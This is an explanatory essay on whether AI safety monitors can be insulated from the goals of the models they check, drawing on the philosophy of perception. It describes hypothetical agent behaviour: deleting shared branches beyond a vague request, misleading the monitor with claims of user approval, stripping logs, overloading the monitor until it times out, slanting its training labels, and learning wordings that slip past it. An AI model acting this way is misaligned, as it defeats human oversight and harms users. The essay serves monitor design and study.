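# Can Safety Monitors Be Kept Informationally Isolated from the Models They Check?

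## Safety monitors and the question of isolation

A safety monitor is an automatic system that judges whether what an AI model reads, writes or does is harmful or unauthorised. Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably, as *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) points out. Many monitors are AI models too, often closely related to the model they check. That relationship raises the question of whether a monitor's verdicts can stay independent of the checked model's goals.

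Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a simple case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and it may exist both on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines a command like this before it runs and allows or blocks it. Anthropic intends it to block this one because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

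In this case, Sonnet 4.6 monitors the coding agent. Such checks are now routine. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI has a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex.

### Some vocabulary

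A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so a new sentence produces new activations from the same weights. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of activations for every token at every layer. The model's context is the text available to it at a given moment.

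Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, selected dataset, such as conversations labelled "harmful" or "harmless". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

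An agent is a model plus the tools and software that let it act over many steps. A transcript is the complete record of one run. In Anthropic's usage, it covers the model's outputs, its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software) and its reasoning. The reasoning that many current models write before they answer or act is called the chain of thought.

### Four ways of building a monitor

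A developer can build a separate classifier by fine-tuning either the monitored model's base model or a smaller related model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard the larger Claude Opus 4, using a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The resulting classifier has its own weights and runs as a separate program. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are also separate fine-tuned classifiers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as reading a policy and answering "safe" or "unsafe".

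Prompting needs no training. The developer writes an instruction, appends the text to be checked, sends both to a general-purpose model and reads the verdict in its reply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind on requests addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of their judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. OpenAI's Auto-review seems to work similarly. The reviewer "is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job", according to a forum reply in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* that appears to quote the product's documentation.

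The distinction between a separate judge and a self-judge can be unclear. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a comparison of monitors on AI agents, the model Kimi K3 scored the runs of two other agents, and each of the three also scored its own. On Kimi K3's own runs, the outside monitor and the self-monitor were therefore the same. A self-judge may work in a fresh context or within the conversation where it acted. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate an action more leniently when they judge it within that conversation.

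A probe does not read text. It is a lightweight classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as its input, and developers train it while holding the model's weights fixed. Kramár and colleagues' simplest version computes a score

s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b

where xⱼ is the list of activations for the j-th of n tokens, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its counterpart in w, adds up the products, and averages over the text. A standard function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason for keeping probes this simple. A very flexible classifier might learn to solve the task by itself, and its success would then reveal little about what the model's activations contain.

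Finally, a developer can train the monitor together with the model. OpenAI trained a code reviewer "as part of" its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a tighter coupling. The researchers scored the model's activations with a probe, changed the model's weights to improve the score, updated the probe on the changed model's activations, and repeated the cycle. They aimed to make the model safer, but the procedure means that the model and the probe each partly shape the other.

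Real systems mix these designs. Cunningham and colleagues' final version screens all traffic with a probe and passes suspicious exchanges to a probe and a fine-tuned classifier working together. Monitors also differ in the information they receive, whether they keep a record of earlier steps, and whether they evaluate the conversation or the action.

### Why monitors come from capable models

Much of the reason is cost. Developing a leading general-purpose system takes hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer who already has one has little reason to build another just to monitor it. Running costs also matter. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers increased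 computation by 23%, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as one reason its deployment was held back.

The other reason is that a monitor must understand the actions it checks. Anthropic instructs its monitor to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script that assembles a command out of pieces, the monitor must work out what the assembled command would do. A list of forbidden words cannot do this, nor can it determine whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server, which depends on ordinary language and on how programmers work. Judging an action takes much of the same skill as performing it, and the obvious source of that skill is the model that performs the action. Kramár and colleagues also think large language models handle kinds of input that differ from their training examples better than probes do.

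### What a goal is

In this setting, a goal is a model's stable disposition to bring about some outcome. Observers identify it from the model's behaviour. If an agent's command to delete branches fails and it tries another, and it does this across many sessions and many wordings of the request, then it has the goal of removing the branches, whether or not anything in it resembles a human wish. The evidence can be firmer in experiments, because researchers train the goal into the model and so know in advance which outcome it tends towards.

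Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may overstep while trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, and it tuned its monitor mainly to catch overstepping and honest mistakes.

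Isolation matters even when an agent has no hidden agenda, because a goal that the user assigned can also put pressure on a monitor. An agent strongly disposed to finish the clean-up may write "the user implicitly approved this", which is as misleading as it would be if the agent had some further purpose.

### Information without influence

A monitor that received nothing from the model it checks would be free of that model's influence but would have nothing to judge. More information often helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective at revealing misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But in Anthropic's auto mode, the monitor did worse on a small set of real overstepping actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool outputs, and Anthropic now removes both. These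 findings are compatible because the same text can both give evidence of a model's plan and argue for it.

Isolation fails when the monitor's verdict shifts in the direction that would serve the monitored model's goal, even though the action, the user's instructions and the relevant facts stay the same. The verdict may properly vary with the goal in other ways. A goal leads to actions, so a monitor that blocks a harmful action is responding to something the goal produced. Signs of a malicious goal in the transcript are also good grounds for suspicion.

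This kind of influence could reach a monitor in three ways. One is the input route, through the material the monitor reads. An agent's assurance that a deletion is safe is an example if it changes the monitor's decision from block to approve.

A monitor is open to influence through the shared-processing route when it uses the same weights, context or activations as the model it monitors. This applies to a model that assesses its own command in the same conversation where it issued it. It also applies to a probe, because the monitored model produces everything the probe reads.

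A monitored model can influence its monitor through the data, labels or weight updates used to train the monitor. If the monitored model labelled the monitor's training examples, its biases could persist in the monitor's weights even after the two systems stop exchanging information.

A monitor and the model it checks may also make the same mistakes because they share a base model, even if neither influences the other. For example, if the base model lacked some knowledge of a programming language, both would fail to recognise the same dangerous command. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, but it isn't caused by influence between the models and needs different remedies.

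### What the study of perception offers

Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether people's beliefs and desires change what they see or only where they look and what they say about it. They call a direct influence on what people see cognitive penetration. A system that resists it is informationally encapsulated, meaning roughly that it can draw only on its input and its own store of information.

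This debate is useful to people who build monitors because it has given researchers practice in distinguishing influences that look alike from outside. Suppose hungry people describe a picture of bread as brighter than other people do. Hunger may have changed how the bread looks to them, made them stare at it longer, or made them readier to answer "bright". They may also have guessed what the experimenter hoped to hear. A change in a monitor's verdicts could likewise have several causes that need to be distinguished. The monitored model's goal might have changed which commands reached the monitor, how the monitor processed a given command, or only how high a score the system required before blocking a command.

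Khullar and colleagues draw on a neighbouring branch of psychology, the study of how people judge their own choices. People tend to put more into a failing course of action because they began it, and to remember the options they chose as better than they were. These are biases of judgement, and a person can have them even if their desires don't affect what they see.

The analogy with perception has limits. Arguments about human vision are partly about what an experience is like for the person who has it, but one can ask what influenced a monitor's score or verdict without supposing that the monitor experiences anything. Also, a person's beliefs and eyesight serve the same person, and knowing what to expect may well help someone make out a shape in fog. A monitor checks another system whose goal may conflict with the monitor's purpose, so an influence that would be harmless or even helpful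 in a person could defeat the point of having a monitor.

Perception also evolved, whereas people design monitors and can inspect their internals. An engineer can retrain a monitor from the same starting weights on different labels, delete a sentence from its input and run the case again, or record every activation that leads to a verdict. This settles some matters that psychologists have to infer, but the recorded activations still need to be interpreted. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain technical conditions, two models that give identical output scores on every input can still differ in their final-layer activations by a change of coordinates. A probe that works on one model may therefore need conversion before it works on the other.

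## What encapsulation and penetration mean

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "informational encapsulation" its standard meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which asked which parts of the mind are modules, or specialised subsystems such as those that recognise faces or parse sentences. He listed nine features that modules tend to have, including speed and automatic operation, and treated encapsulation as more or less essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing an input, it can use only that input and the information stored within the system. In a passage from 2000, quoted in Wu's *Shaking up the mind's ground floor*, Fodor pictures a computer that turns inputs into outputs and can consult only its own database, or proprietary store, along the way.

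Fodor's example is the parser, the part of the mind that works out the structure of speech. It infers which words the speaker intended, and in which grammatical arrangement, using only the acoustic information from the ear and the grammar of the language. The listener's opinion of the speaker, for instance, doesn't affect the result.

The best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer. A viewer who measures both lines and finds them equal still sees them as unequal. The viewer now has information that would correct the error, but the visual system does not use it. As Fodor put it, the data that bear on perception include "considerably less than the organism may know". The example also shows that when an encapsulated system is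 wrong, it will stay wrong even if better information is available elsewhere.

*Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) distinguishes encapsulation from domain specificity by when the restriction applies. Domain specificity limits the inputs a mechanism can process at all, while encapsulation limits the information it can use once it has started. Anthropic's classifier for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a narrow domain, but whether it is encapsulated depends on what other information it can use while judging a question.

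Encapsulation is also a matter of degree, and it always holds relative to some other system, as Abid points out in *Two Varieties of Cognitive Penetration*. A monitor could be closed to the goals of the model it checks but open to a regularly updated list of malicious websites.

Information that a system looks up while it works does not count as part of its input. Without this rule, every system would be encapsulated, because anything it consulted would be input by definition.

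### Inaccessibility and impenetrability

Encapsulation restricts the information that flows into a system. Fodor also described a restriction on what flows out, which he called limited central accessibility. For example, a person who understands a spoken sentence is aware of its meaning but cannot report the sound patterns and grammatical structures that the mind computed to reach it.

A monitor can have either property without the other. Suppose a developer hides the monitor's scores from a coding agent so that the agent cannot learn which wordings get through. The agent can no longer access the monitor's workings, but its messages may influence the monitor as much as before.

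The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced a different idea, cognitive impenetrability. A system is cognitively impenetrable if beliefs, desires and similar states do not directly influence how it operates. This is a weaker requirement than encapsulation, because it excludes only one kind of outside information. The McGurk effect is the standard example of the difference. Experimenters play a video of a person saying "ga" with a recording of "ba" as the soundtrack, and viewers hear "da". Speech perception evidently uses information from sight, though the listener's beliefs may still have no direct influence on it.

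Defenders of encapsulation reply that if speech perception is a single system that takes both sound and sight as inputs, the McGurk effect involves no outside information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply for speech but doubts that it works everywhere. When people see one flash of light accompanied by two beeps, they often report two flashes, and there is no obvious specialised system that handles both. Even so, Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, deny that such effects show penetration by belief. The sounds alter what people see within about a tenth of a second, whether or not the viewer wants them to.

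A similar question about boundaries arises for the parser. Listeners who hear "legislatures" with a cough in place of the first "s" tend to hear the missing sound anyway. The parser might restore the sound using only its own store of English words, since only one word fits. But listeners also hear "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange", where a word list alone would not decide between them. Whether this breaches encapsulation depends on how much we include in the parser's store. Anyone who calls a monitor encapsulated must also decide what belongs to the monitor, and should say so before testing it.

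### Three criteria for penetration

In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, Pylyshyn calls a system cognitively penetrable if a person's goals and beliefs can alter what it computes "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change makes sense given what those goals and beliefs are about. Most mental activity is penetrable in this sense. For example, a crossword solver who learns a new fact may change an answer to fit it. Pylyshyn claimed that a large part of vision is cognitively impenetrable. This part, which he called early vision, works out the shapes and surfaces of objects.

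His definition contains several requirements, and each one runs into awkward cases.

**The influence must change the processing, not only the input.** A desire to see darkness can change what a person sees by leading them to close their eyes. Firestone and Scholl regard this case as trivial because the visual system still does what it always does with the light it receives. Less obviously, fear widens the eyes and disgust narrows them, which affects how sharply and how sensitively a person sees, but only by changing the light that reaches the retina. Similarly, an agent that deletes lines from a log before its monitor reads it changes only the monitor's input. The monitor's failure to catch the agent may be serious, but the agent has not penetrated the monitor's processing.

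How strictly to apply this requirement is disputed. Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*, thinks that insisting on exactly the same viewing conditions excludes too much. Suppose a person in a room with yellow lighting sees a banana as yellower than it is. The lighting may explain the whole effect, or only part of it, with the person's belief that bananas are yellow explaining the rest. Finley would rule out penetration only if the change in conditions explains the whole effect.

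**The influence must be direct.** *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* (Lupyan, 2017) reproduces an imaginary dialogue that Fodor wrote to mock looser standards. One speaker says he can choose how fast his heart beats. Asked how, he says he touches his toes a hundred times. This doesn't show that his heart responds to his intentions, because the exercise would have the same effect if he only wanted to stretch.

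Lupyan answers with a placebo experiment that is harder to dismiss. Experimenters gave people an inert substance that they believed was a painkiller, and then an electric shock. The people felt less pain and their heart rates fell. A drug that blocks the body's opioid receptors cancelled both effects, so the belief had apparently worked by releasing the body's own opioids. This doesn't mean that the opioids slowed the heart instead of the belief, as a critic might say, because a belief has to work through some mechanism. If any intermediate step disqualified an influence, nothing would count as direct.

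Gross (2017), in *Cognitive Penetration and Attention*, instead interprets directness as a matter of access, meaning that the system must use the belief's content in its own computation. Suppose a designer needs something red to balance a composition and believes there is a red object to her left. She attends to the left and sees it. Her belief helped cause what she saw, and the two match in content. On Gross's reading, the influence is still indirect because the belief only affected where she attended, and her visual system never used it as information about the scene.

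**The influence must be coherent with the content of the belief or desire.** Finley describes a woman who expects to give a bad presentation and whose vision then blurs. Her belief caused the blur in an understandable way, but it did so through adrenaline and eye strain. The belief that she will perform badly contains no information about how sharp the room is, so it doesn't support seeing the room as blurred. The belief that bananas are yellow, by contrast, is relevant to what colour a banana probably is.

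A monitor could go wrong in a similarly incoherent way. Suppose an agent's goal of finishing a job leads it to run so many processes that the monitor, on the same machine, times out and returns errors. The goal has caused the errors, but only in the way that adrenaline blurs vision. The influence would be coherent only if the monitor used something that represents the agent's goal and approved the command as a result.

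### The dispute over attention

People attend to things because of what they believe and want, and attention changes what they see. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as penetration. There is little dispute about overt attention, which involves moving the eyes or head, because it plainly changes the input. They mainly disagree about covert attention, which people can shift without moving their gaze.

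Pylyshyn holds that attention acts outside early vision, either beforehand, by selecting its input, or afterwards, by selecting among its outputs. Firestone and Scholl similarly compare shifting attention to turning off the lights. The reason the lights went off does not change the visual effect, and they argue that the reason a person attended to something does not change it either.

Lupyan accepts this for attention to places. Attending to the left helps a person see whatever is there, whether they are looking for cars or pedestrians. But people can also attend to a kind of thing. Someone who attends to cars gets better at seeing cars in particular, so the change in perception matches the content of their goal. Lupyan concludes that attention is one of the mechanisms by which knowledge affects sight, and that researchers who try to exclude it are wrong to treat it as a confound.

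Christopher Mole objects to the picture of attention as a separate faculty that acts on perception from outside. As Gross reports his view, covert attention occurs within perceptual processing, so a belief that directs attention acts on perception directly. Wu goes further with a computational argument. When someone intends to act on one of two objects, he argues, the visual system uses information about the intended target to determine how to process what is in view. He proposes that it is enough for penetration that vision computes over information from cognition and that this explains why vision produced one output rather than another from the same input. Stokes takes a middle position in *Attention and the Cognitive Penetrability of Perception*. He agrees that appeals to spatial attention explain away some supposed cases of penetration, but thinks they oversimplify the roles attention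 can play.

Gross grants the critics their strongest factual point, that attention may operate at every stage of early vision, and still denies that this is penetration in Pylyshyn's sense. He represents the process as

p = f(s, a)

where s is the signal from the senses, a is an "attentional command" that determines how much weight parts of the signal receive, and p is what the person perceives. If the command is not a cognitive state, then no cognitive state enters the computation. If it is one, its content is something like "attend to this, this much", and an instruction is no evidence of what is there. Turning on a lamp may allow someone to see a red cushion, but the fact that they turned it on does nothing to support the claim that the cushion is red.

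Quilty-Dunn, in *Attention and Encapsulation*, thinks both sides have treated two different properties as one. Encapsulation is about architecture and depends on which stored information a process can access, while penetration is about meaning and depends on whether the content of a belief shapes the content of what a person perceives. Attention can strengthen some signals and weaken others without adding any belief to the information the perceptual process can access. A system might therefore be both encapsulated and penetrated. This contradicts the more common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a first approximation, that encapsulation guarantees impenetrability.

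Much of this disagreement is about which effects should be called "penetration", and Gross concludes that researchers should use several notions. Quilty-Dunn's distinction is still the most useful part of the debate for monitors, because he also concedes that attention can do damage even when the perceptual system is encapsulated. If a belief guides attention and so distorts what a person sees, the person may then cite what they saw as support for the belief.

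Something comparable could happen in a monitor with two stages, in which a cheap screening program picks out passages from a long transcript and a more capable judge reads only those. If the monitored model's goal influenced the selection, the judge could reach a skewed verdict although its weights, its rules and its access to information were exactly as the designer intended. An inspection of the judge's architecture would find nothing wrong. (Language models also contain a component called attention, which sets how much each token contributes to the processing of others. The shared name does not settle whether these philosophical arguments apply to it.)

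### Influence at the time and influence over time

The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between societies and with age. Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible than adults in many other places, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are almost immune. Something in people's long experience apparently affects how their visual systems treat the two lines, although learning that the lines are equal does not immediately change how long they look.

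Philosophers distinguish synchronic influence, which occurs while a system is processing an input, from diachronic influence, which builds up over learning or development. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich used the Müller-Lyer findings to argue for diachronic influence on vision. They say the evidence shows variation only during a critical stage of childhood and does not show that adults' visual systems remain open to such influence.

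Changes in perception over time don't always come from knowledge. People are more likely to see a familiar outline, such as a woman in profile, as an object standing out from its background. Turning the outline upside down removes the effect, even when the viewer knows what the shape is. Firestone and Scholl infer that repeated exposure has made the visual system more sensitive to certain contours, and that knowledge of the shape plays no part.

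Quilty-Dunn treats encapsulation as purely synchronic, meaning that it concerns what is in the proprietary store at a given moment, not how it got there. Learning may bring a person's concepts into the store over time without making the system less encapsulated.

This qualification matters for monitors because training produces a typical monitor's store. A developer can freeze a classifier's weights, run it on a separate machine and cut every connection to the monitored model. That would prevent almost any synchronic influence except through the text the classifier reads, but it would not undo the effect of slanted training labels on the weights.

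### A condition for monitors

These distinctions make it possible to state fairly precisely what it would mean for a monitor to be insulated from the goals of the model it checks. Let x be the monitor's input, D its proprietary store, g the monitored model's goal and v the monitor's verdict. The condition is

P(v | x, D, do(g)) = P(v | x, D)

The left side is the probability of a verdict, given the input x and the store D, when an experimenter sets the monitored model's goal to g. The notation do(g), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the experimenter gives the model that goal, for instance by training, instead of finding a model that already has it. The right side is the probability of the same verdict given only x and D. If the two sides are equal for every goal, changing the goal does not affect the verdict's probability once x and D are fixed.

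The condition uses probabilities because many monitors are language models that can return different verdicts on the same text. For example, a monitor might read a saved transcript in which an agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, and block the command in 80 of 100 runs. The experimenter then replaces the agent with a version trained to finish clean-ups regardless of the consequences, but shows the monitor the same transcript. If the monitor still blocks the command in about 80 of 100 runs, this fits the condition. If it blocks the command in only 50, something other than the transcript and the monitor's own store is influencing the verdict.

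The condition resembles definitions from the debate about vision. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, defines penetration as the possibility that two people who see and attend to the same things under the same external conditions have visual experiences with different contents because their beliefs, desires or moods differ. She holds attention fixed mainly to keep the discussion manageable, and allows that influences on attention may count as penetration in a broader sense.

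A monitor that runs as a separate program can easily satisfy the condition. The equation holds whenever the verdict depends only on x, D and random variation unrelated to the goal. The question is harder when the monitor shares components with the model it checks.

When a model judges its own actions, its goal is a disposition of the same weights that produce the verdict. If those weights count as part of D, nobody can change g while holding D fixed, so the condition cannot be tested. It makes more sense to say that weights the monitored model also uses are not proprietary to the monitor, so any influence through them counts as a breach.

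Whether a probe satisfies the condition also depends on what counts as its input x. If x is the activations it reads, a probe with fixed weights satisfies the condition trivially, since the same activations always give the same score. If x is the text that the monitored model was processing, the score may change with the goal, because a model trained towards a different goal can compute different activations from the same text. Fodor's bookkeeping rule suggests treating the text as the input whenever the point is to judge the text. Otherwise one could make any monitor look insulated by counting the goal's effects as part of its input.

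Even a monitor that meets the condition may be heavily influenced by the goal, because the goal may already have shaped x or D. When the condition holds, the overall effect of a goal on verdicts is

P(v | do(g)) = Σ P(v | x, D) · P(x, D | do(g))

where the sum runs over all possible combinations of input and store. The first factor, how the monitor responds to a given case, does not depend on g. The second, how likely each combination is, may depend on it a great deal. An agent bent on deleting branches may write that the user has approved the deletion, which changes x. A monitored model that labels training data may change D.

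A good monitor should block a destructive agent more often, so requiring P(v | do(g)) to be the same for every goal would be the wrong fix for this. The condition therefore rules out only influence that bypasses the input and the store. Influence that passes through them must be judged separately for legitimacy.

The condition is stricter than the absence of penetration in another respect. Any dependence on g violates it, including the incoherent kind that arises when a busy agent leaves the monitor too little computing time. Gross stresses that statistical or counterfactual dependence is not enough for penetration in Pylyshyn's sense. A developer still has good reason to adopt the stricter standard, since a harmful command does the same harm whether it gets through because the monitor timed out or because its judgement was corrupted. Once a test has found a violation, the criteria of directness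 and coherence can help identify its cause.

### Why a penetrated verdict is poor evidence

In Siegel's best-known example, Jill believes that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his face look angry to her when she sees him, and she takes his angry look as further support for the belief.

From Jill's point of view, she has checked her belief against the world. But the belief produced the appearance, so she is only doing what Siegel calls "checking your beliefs against your beliefs". Siegel compares this to gossip in which Jill tells Jack something, and Jack forgets who told him and later repeats it to her. It would be silly for Jill to treat his report as much confirmation, because it originally came from her.

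The same loop could occur with a monitor. Suppose a coding agent judges a set of branches safe to delete, its assessment reaches the monitor through shared processing, and the monitor returns "authorised". A developer reading the log may count the agent's confidence and the monitor's agreement as two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

Philosophers disagree about why Jill's experience is poor evidence. In a reply to a reader of *(Ir)rational perception*, Siegel acknowledges a rival explanation that Jack Lyons and Harmen Ghijsen have developed. On their view, Jill's experience is weak evidence because it comes from an unreliable kind of process, one that often makes people look angry when they aren't.

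A calculation with invented figures shows how much this sort of unreliability could matter. Suppose one command in ten is harmful, and a monitor approves 95% of harmless commands and 5% of harmful ones. Its approval lowers the probability that a command is harmful from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose the agent's goal biases the monitor towards approval, so that it approves 80% of harmful commands and still approves 95% of harmless ones. Its approval then lowers the probability only to about 8.6%, so someone who relies on it learns almost nothing.

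The two explanations differ when penetration improves accuracy, which Siegel allows can happen. An X-ray may look different to a trained radiologist, who gets more information from it as a result. By analogy, a monitor that shared the aims of a well-behaved agent might interpret the agent's commands more accurately than an outsider could. But it would be accurate only as long as the agent's goals were good. One purpose of a monitor is to guard against bad goals, and good results from the well-behaved agent would not show how the monitor performs when the agent's goals are bad.

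### Bias and noise

A monitor can be inaccurate without being penetrated. The human visual system infers an object's shape from its shading by assuming that light comes from above and slightly to the left. This assumption can mislead when the light comes from a lamp on the floor. Quilty-Dunn uses it as an example of information in a system's own store, and Pylyshyn treats such built-in assumptions as part of vision's design, uninfluenced by the viewer's beliefs. The resulting errors don't depend on what the viewer wants to see.

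A monitor that blocks too many commands containing the word "delete" is biased in this sense, provided it does so whatever the agent's goal. A monitor that blocks a particular harmful command in only 60 runs out of 100 is noisy, with a false-negative rate of 40% on that command. Both satisfy the condition if their error rates stay the same when the goal changes. Developers can run a noisy monitor several times and pool the verdicts, or adjust the threshold of one that is consistently too strict. These remedies are less dependable against penetration because the size of the error varies with what the monitored model is trying to achieve. A threshold chosen while testing one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

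Bias still matters for insulation. An agent may learn by trial and error that its monitor is lenient towards commands with reassuring comments, and start adding them. The monitor's processing has not changed, but the agent, in pursuit of its goal, now writes input that exploits a weakness the monitor already had.

A bias may also have originated with the monitored model. Two classifiers could be equally lenient towards deletions, one because it learned from labels that tired human annotators got wrong, and the other because it learned from labels that the monitored model had slanted to suit its goal. The two could even have identical weights, in which case no test of the finished classifiers would tell them apart, and a developer would have to look at where the labels came from.

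## What experiments on human perception showed, and why they are disputed

Psychologists have often reported that people's beliefs, desires or circumstances change what they see. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that made such claims, and argued that none provides compelling evidence. Their article appeared with 34 commentaries by 103 researchers, many of whom disagreed.

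### Coins, hills, rooms and bananas

In 1947, Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than wealthy children did. The study started a movement called the New Look, which held that needs and values shape perception. The movement lost ground when other researchers tried to repeat its results. Carter and Schooler found in 1949 that value affected size estimates only when people judged from memory, not while they were looking at the object. Others tested different valuable objects and symbols, many of which had no effect.

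Researchers made similar claims decades later. Bhalla and Proffitt reported in 1999 that people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. In 2012, Banerjee and colleagues asked people to recall something ethical or unethical they had done and then rate the room's brightness on a numerical scale. Those who recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker.

The most widely respected evidence concerns memory colour, in which knowing an object's usual colour supposedly changes the colour it appears to have. In 2006, Hansen, Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed people a picture of a banana and asked them to adjust its colour until it was grey. Scientific American reported that all 14 participants made it slightly blue, by 4 to 13%. According to Gegenfurtner, a truly grey banana still looked yellow to them, so they added blue, the opposite colour, to cancel it.

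In all these experiments, the evidence is something a person said or did. Before responding, the person attends to part of the scene, the visual system processes it, and the person may compare it with a memory, draw a conclusion and decide what to tell the experimenter. A belief could affect any of these steps. Firestone and Scholl describe six pitfalls that can lead researchers to attribute an effect to vision when it has some other cause.

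### The El Greco fallacy

Most of these experiments test only whether an effect appears where the theory predicts it. Firestone and Scholl call this an overly confirmatory strategy, because a theory of perception also predicts that the effect should be absent in some conditions, which few researchers test.

The main example comes from art history. The painter El Greco gave his figures oddly long bodies. Some people once thought he did this because an astigmatism stretched everything he saw, but that can't be the reason, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too. To make a painted figure match the stretched figure in front of him, he would have painted it with normal proportions.

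The same reasoning applies to the study of room brightness. Suppose, with invented figures, that recalling a misdeed makes everything look 10% darker. A room with a brightness of 50 then looks like 45, but so does a grey patch with a brightness of 50. Because the distortion affects both equally, a person asked to choose the patch that matches the room should choose the same one as someone who recalled a good deed.

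Firestone and Scholl ran this version of the experiment, replacing the numerical scale with grey patches. People who had recalled an unethical act still chose a darker patch. A general darkening of vision could not have produced the effect in this version.

Firestone and Scholl applied the same test to Stefanucci and Geuss's report that holding a wide rod across the body makes the gap between two poles look narrower, supposedly because the gap becomes harder to walk through. Participants in the original study estimated the gap by telling the experimenter how far to extend a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second pair of poles, which formed another gap that a person could walk through. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have made both look narrower and the effect should have vanished, but participants still gave narrower estimates when they held the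 rod.

This method has an advantage over failing to repeat a result, which may only mean that the experiment was too small. Here the researchers found an effect where there should be none if the perceptual explanation were correct. But the method works only if the supposed distortion affects the measuring device as much as the thing measured. Hackel and 15 colleagues objected that people meant to pass through only the first gap, so the rod may not have affected how the second looked. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked participants to imagine walking through both gaps on every trial.

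### Judgement and the wish to comply

People can judge that something is far away even if it doesn't look far away. Witt and colleagues found that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. In 2009, Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked some participants how far away the target "visually appears" and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. The heavy ball increased the estimates only in the second group, which suggests that it changed people's conclusions about the distance rather than how far away the target looked.

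An experiment with darts supports the same conclusion. People who threw badly later estimated the target to be smaller, but this link between performance and estimated size disappeared when Wesp and Gasper told participants beforehand that the darts were faulty. Participants had apparently given smaller estimates to explain their poor throws, and no longer needed to once they could blame the darts.

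In both cases, people may sincerely have believed what they reported. But participants may also adjust their answers to suit what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call task demand. This could easily have happened in the backpack study, because the experimenter handed people a heavy backpack without explanation and then asked how steep a hill was, which made the purpose easy to guess.

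In 2009, Durgin and colleagues gave participants a false but plausible reason for the backpack, telling them it held equipment to monitor them during the climb. The backpack then no longer raised their estimates of steepness. When the researchers later asked participants what they thought the experiment was testing, many described the hypothesis, and only those people had given steeper estimates. This is strong evidence because it links the effect to the people who had guessed the purpose.

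Firestone and Scholl also attribute another result partly to the demands of the task, though on weaker evidence. Balcetis and Dunning had people throw a beanbag towards a gift card on the ground, which the closest thrower would win. People threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, as if the valuable card looked nearer. Durgin and colleagues suspected that people threw short on purpose, either to allow for the beanbag's bounce or because they feared that overshooting would disqualify them. When the instructions were changed so that people had to hit the card, they threw farther.

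Balcetis and Cole replied that this experiment did not reproduce the original effect of the card's value. It showed that instructions can alter throws, but not that instructions explain the difference between the two cards. They also argued that a cover story creates its own task demands, because participants may form new guesses about what the researchers want.

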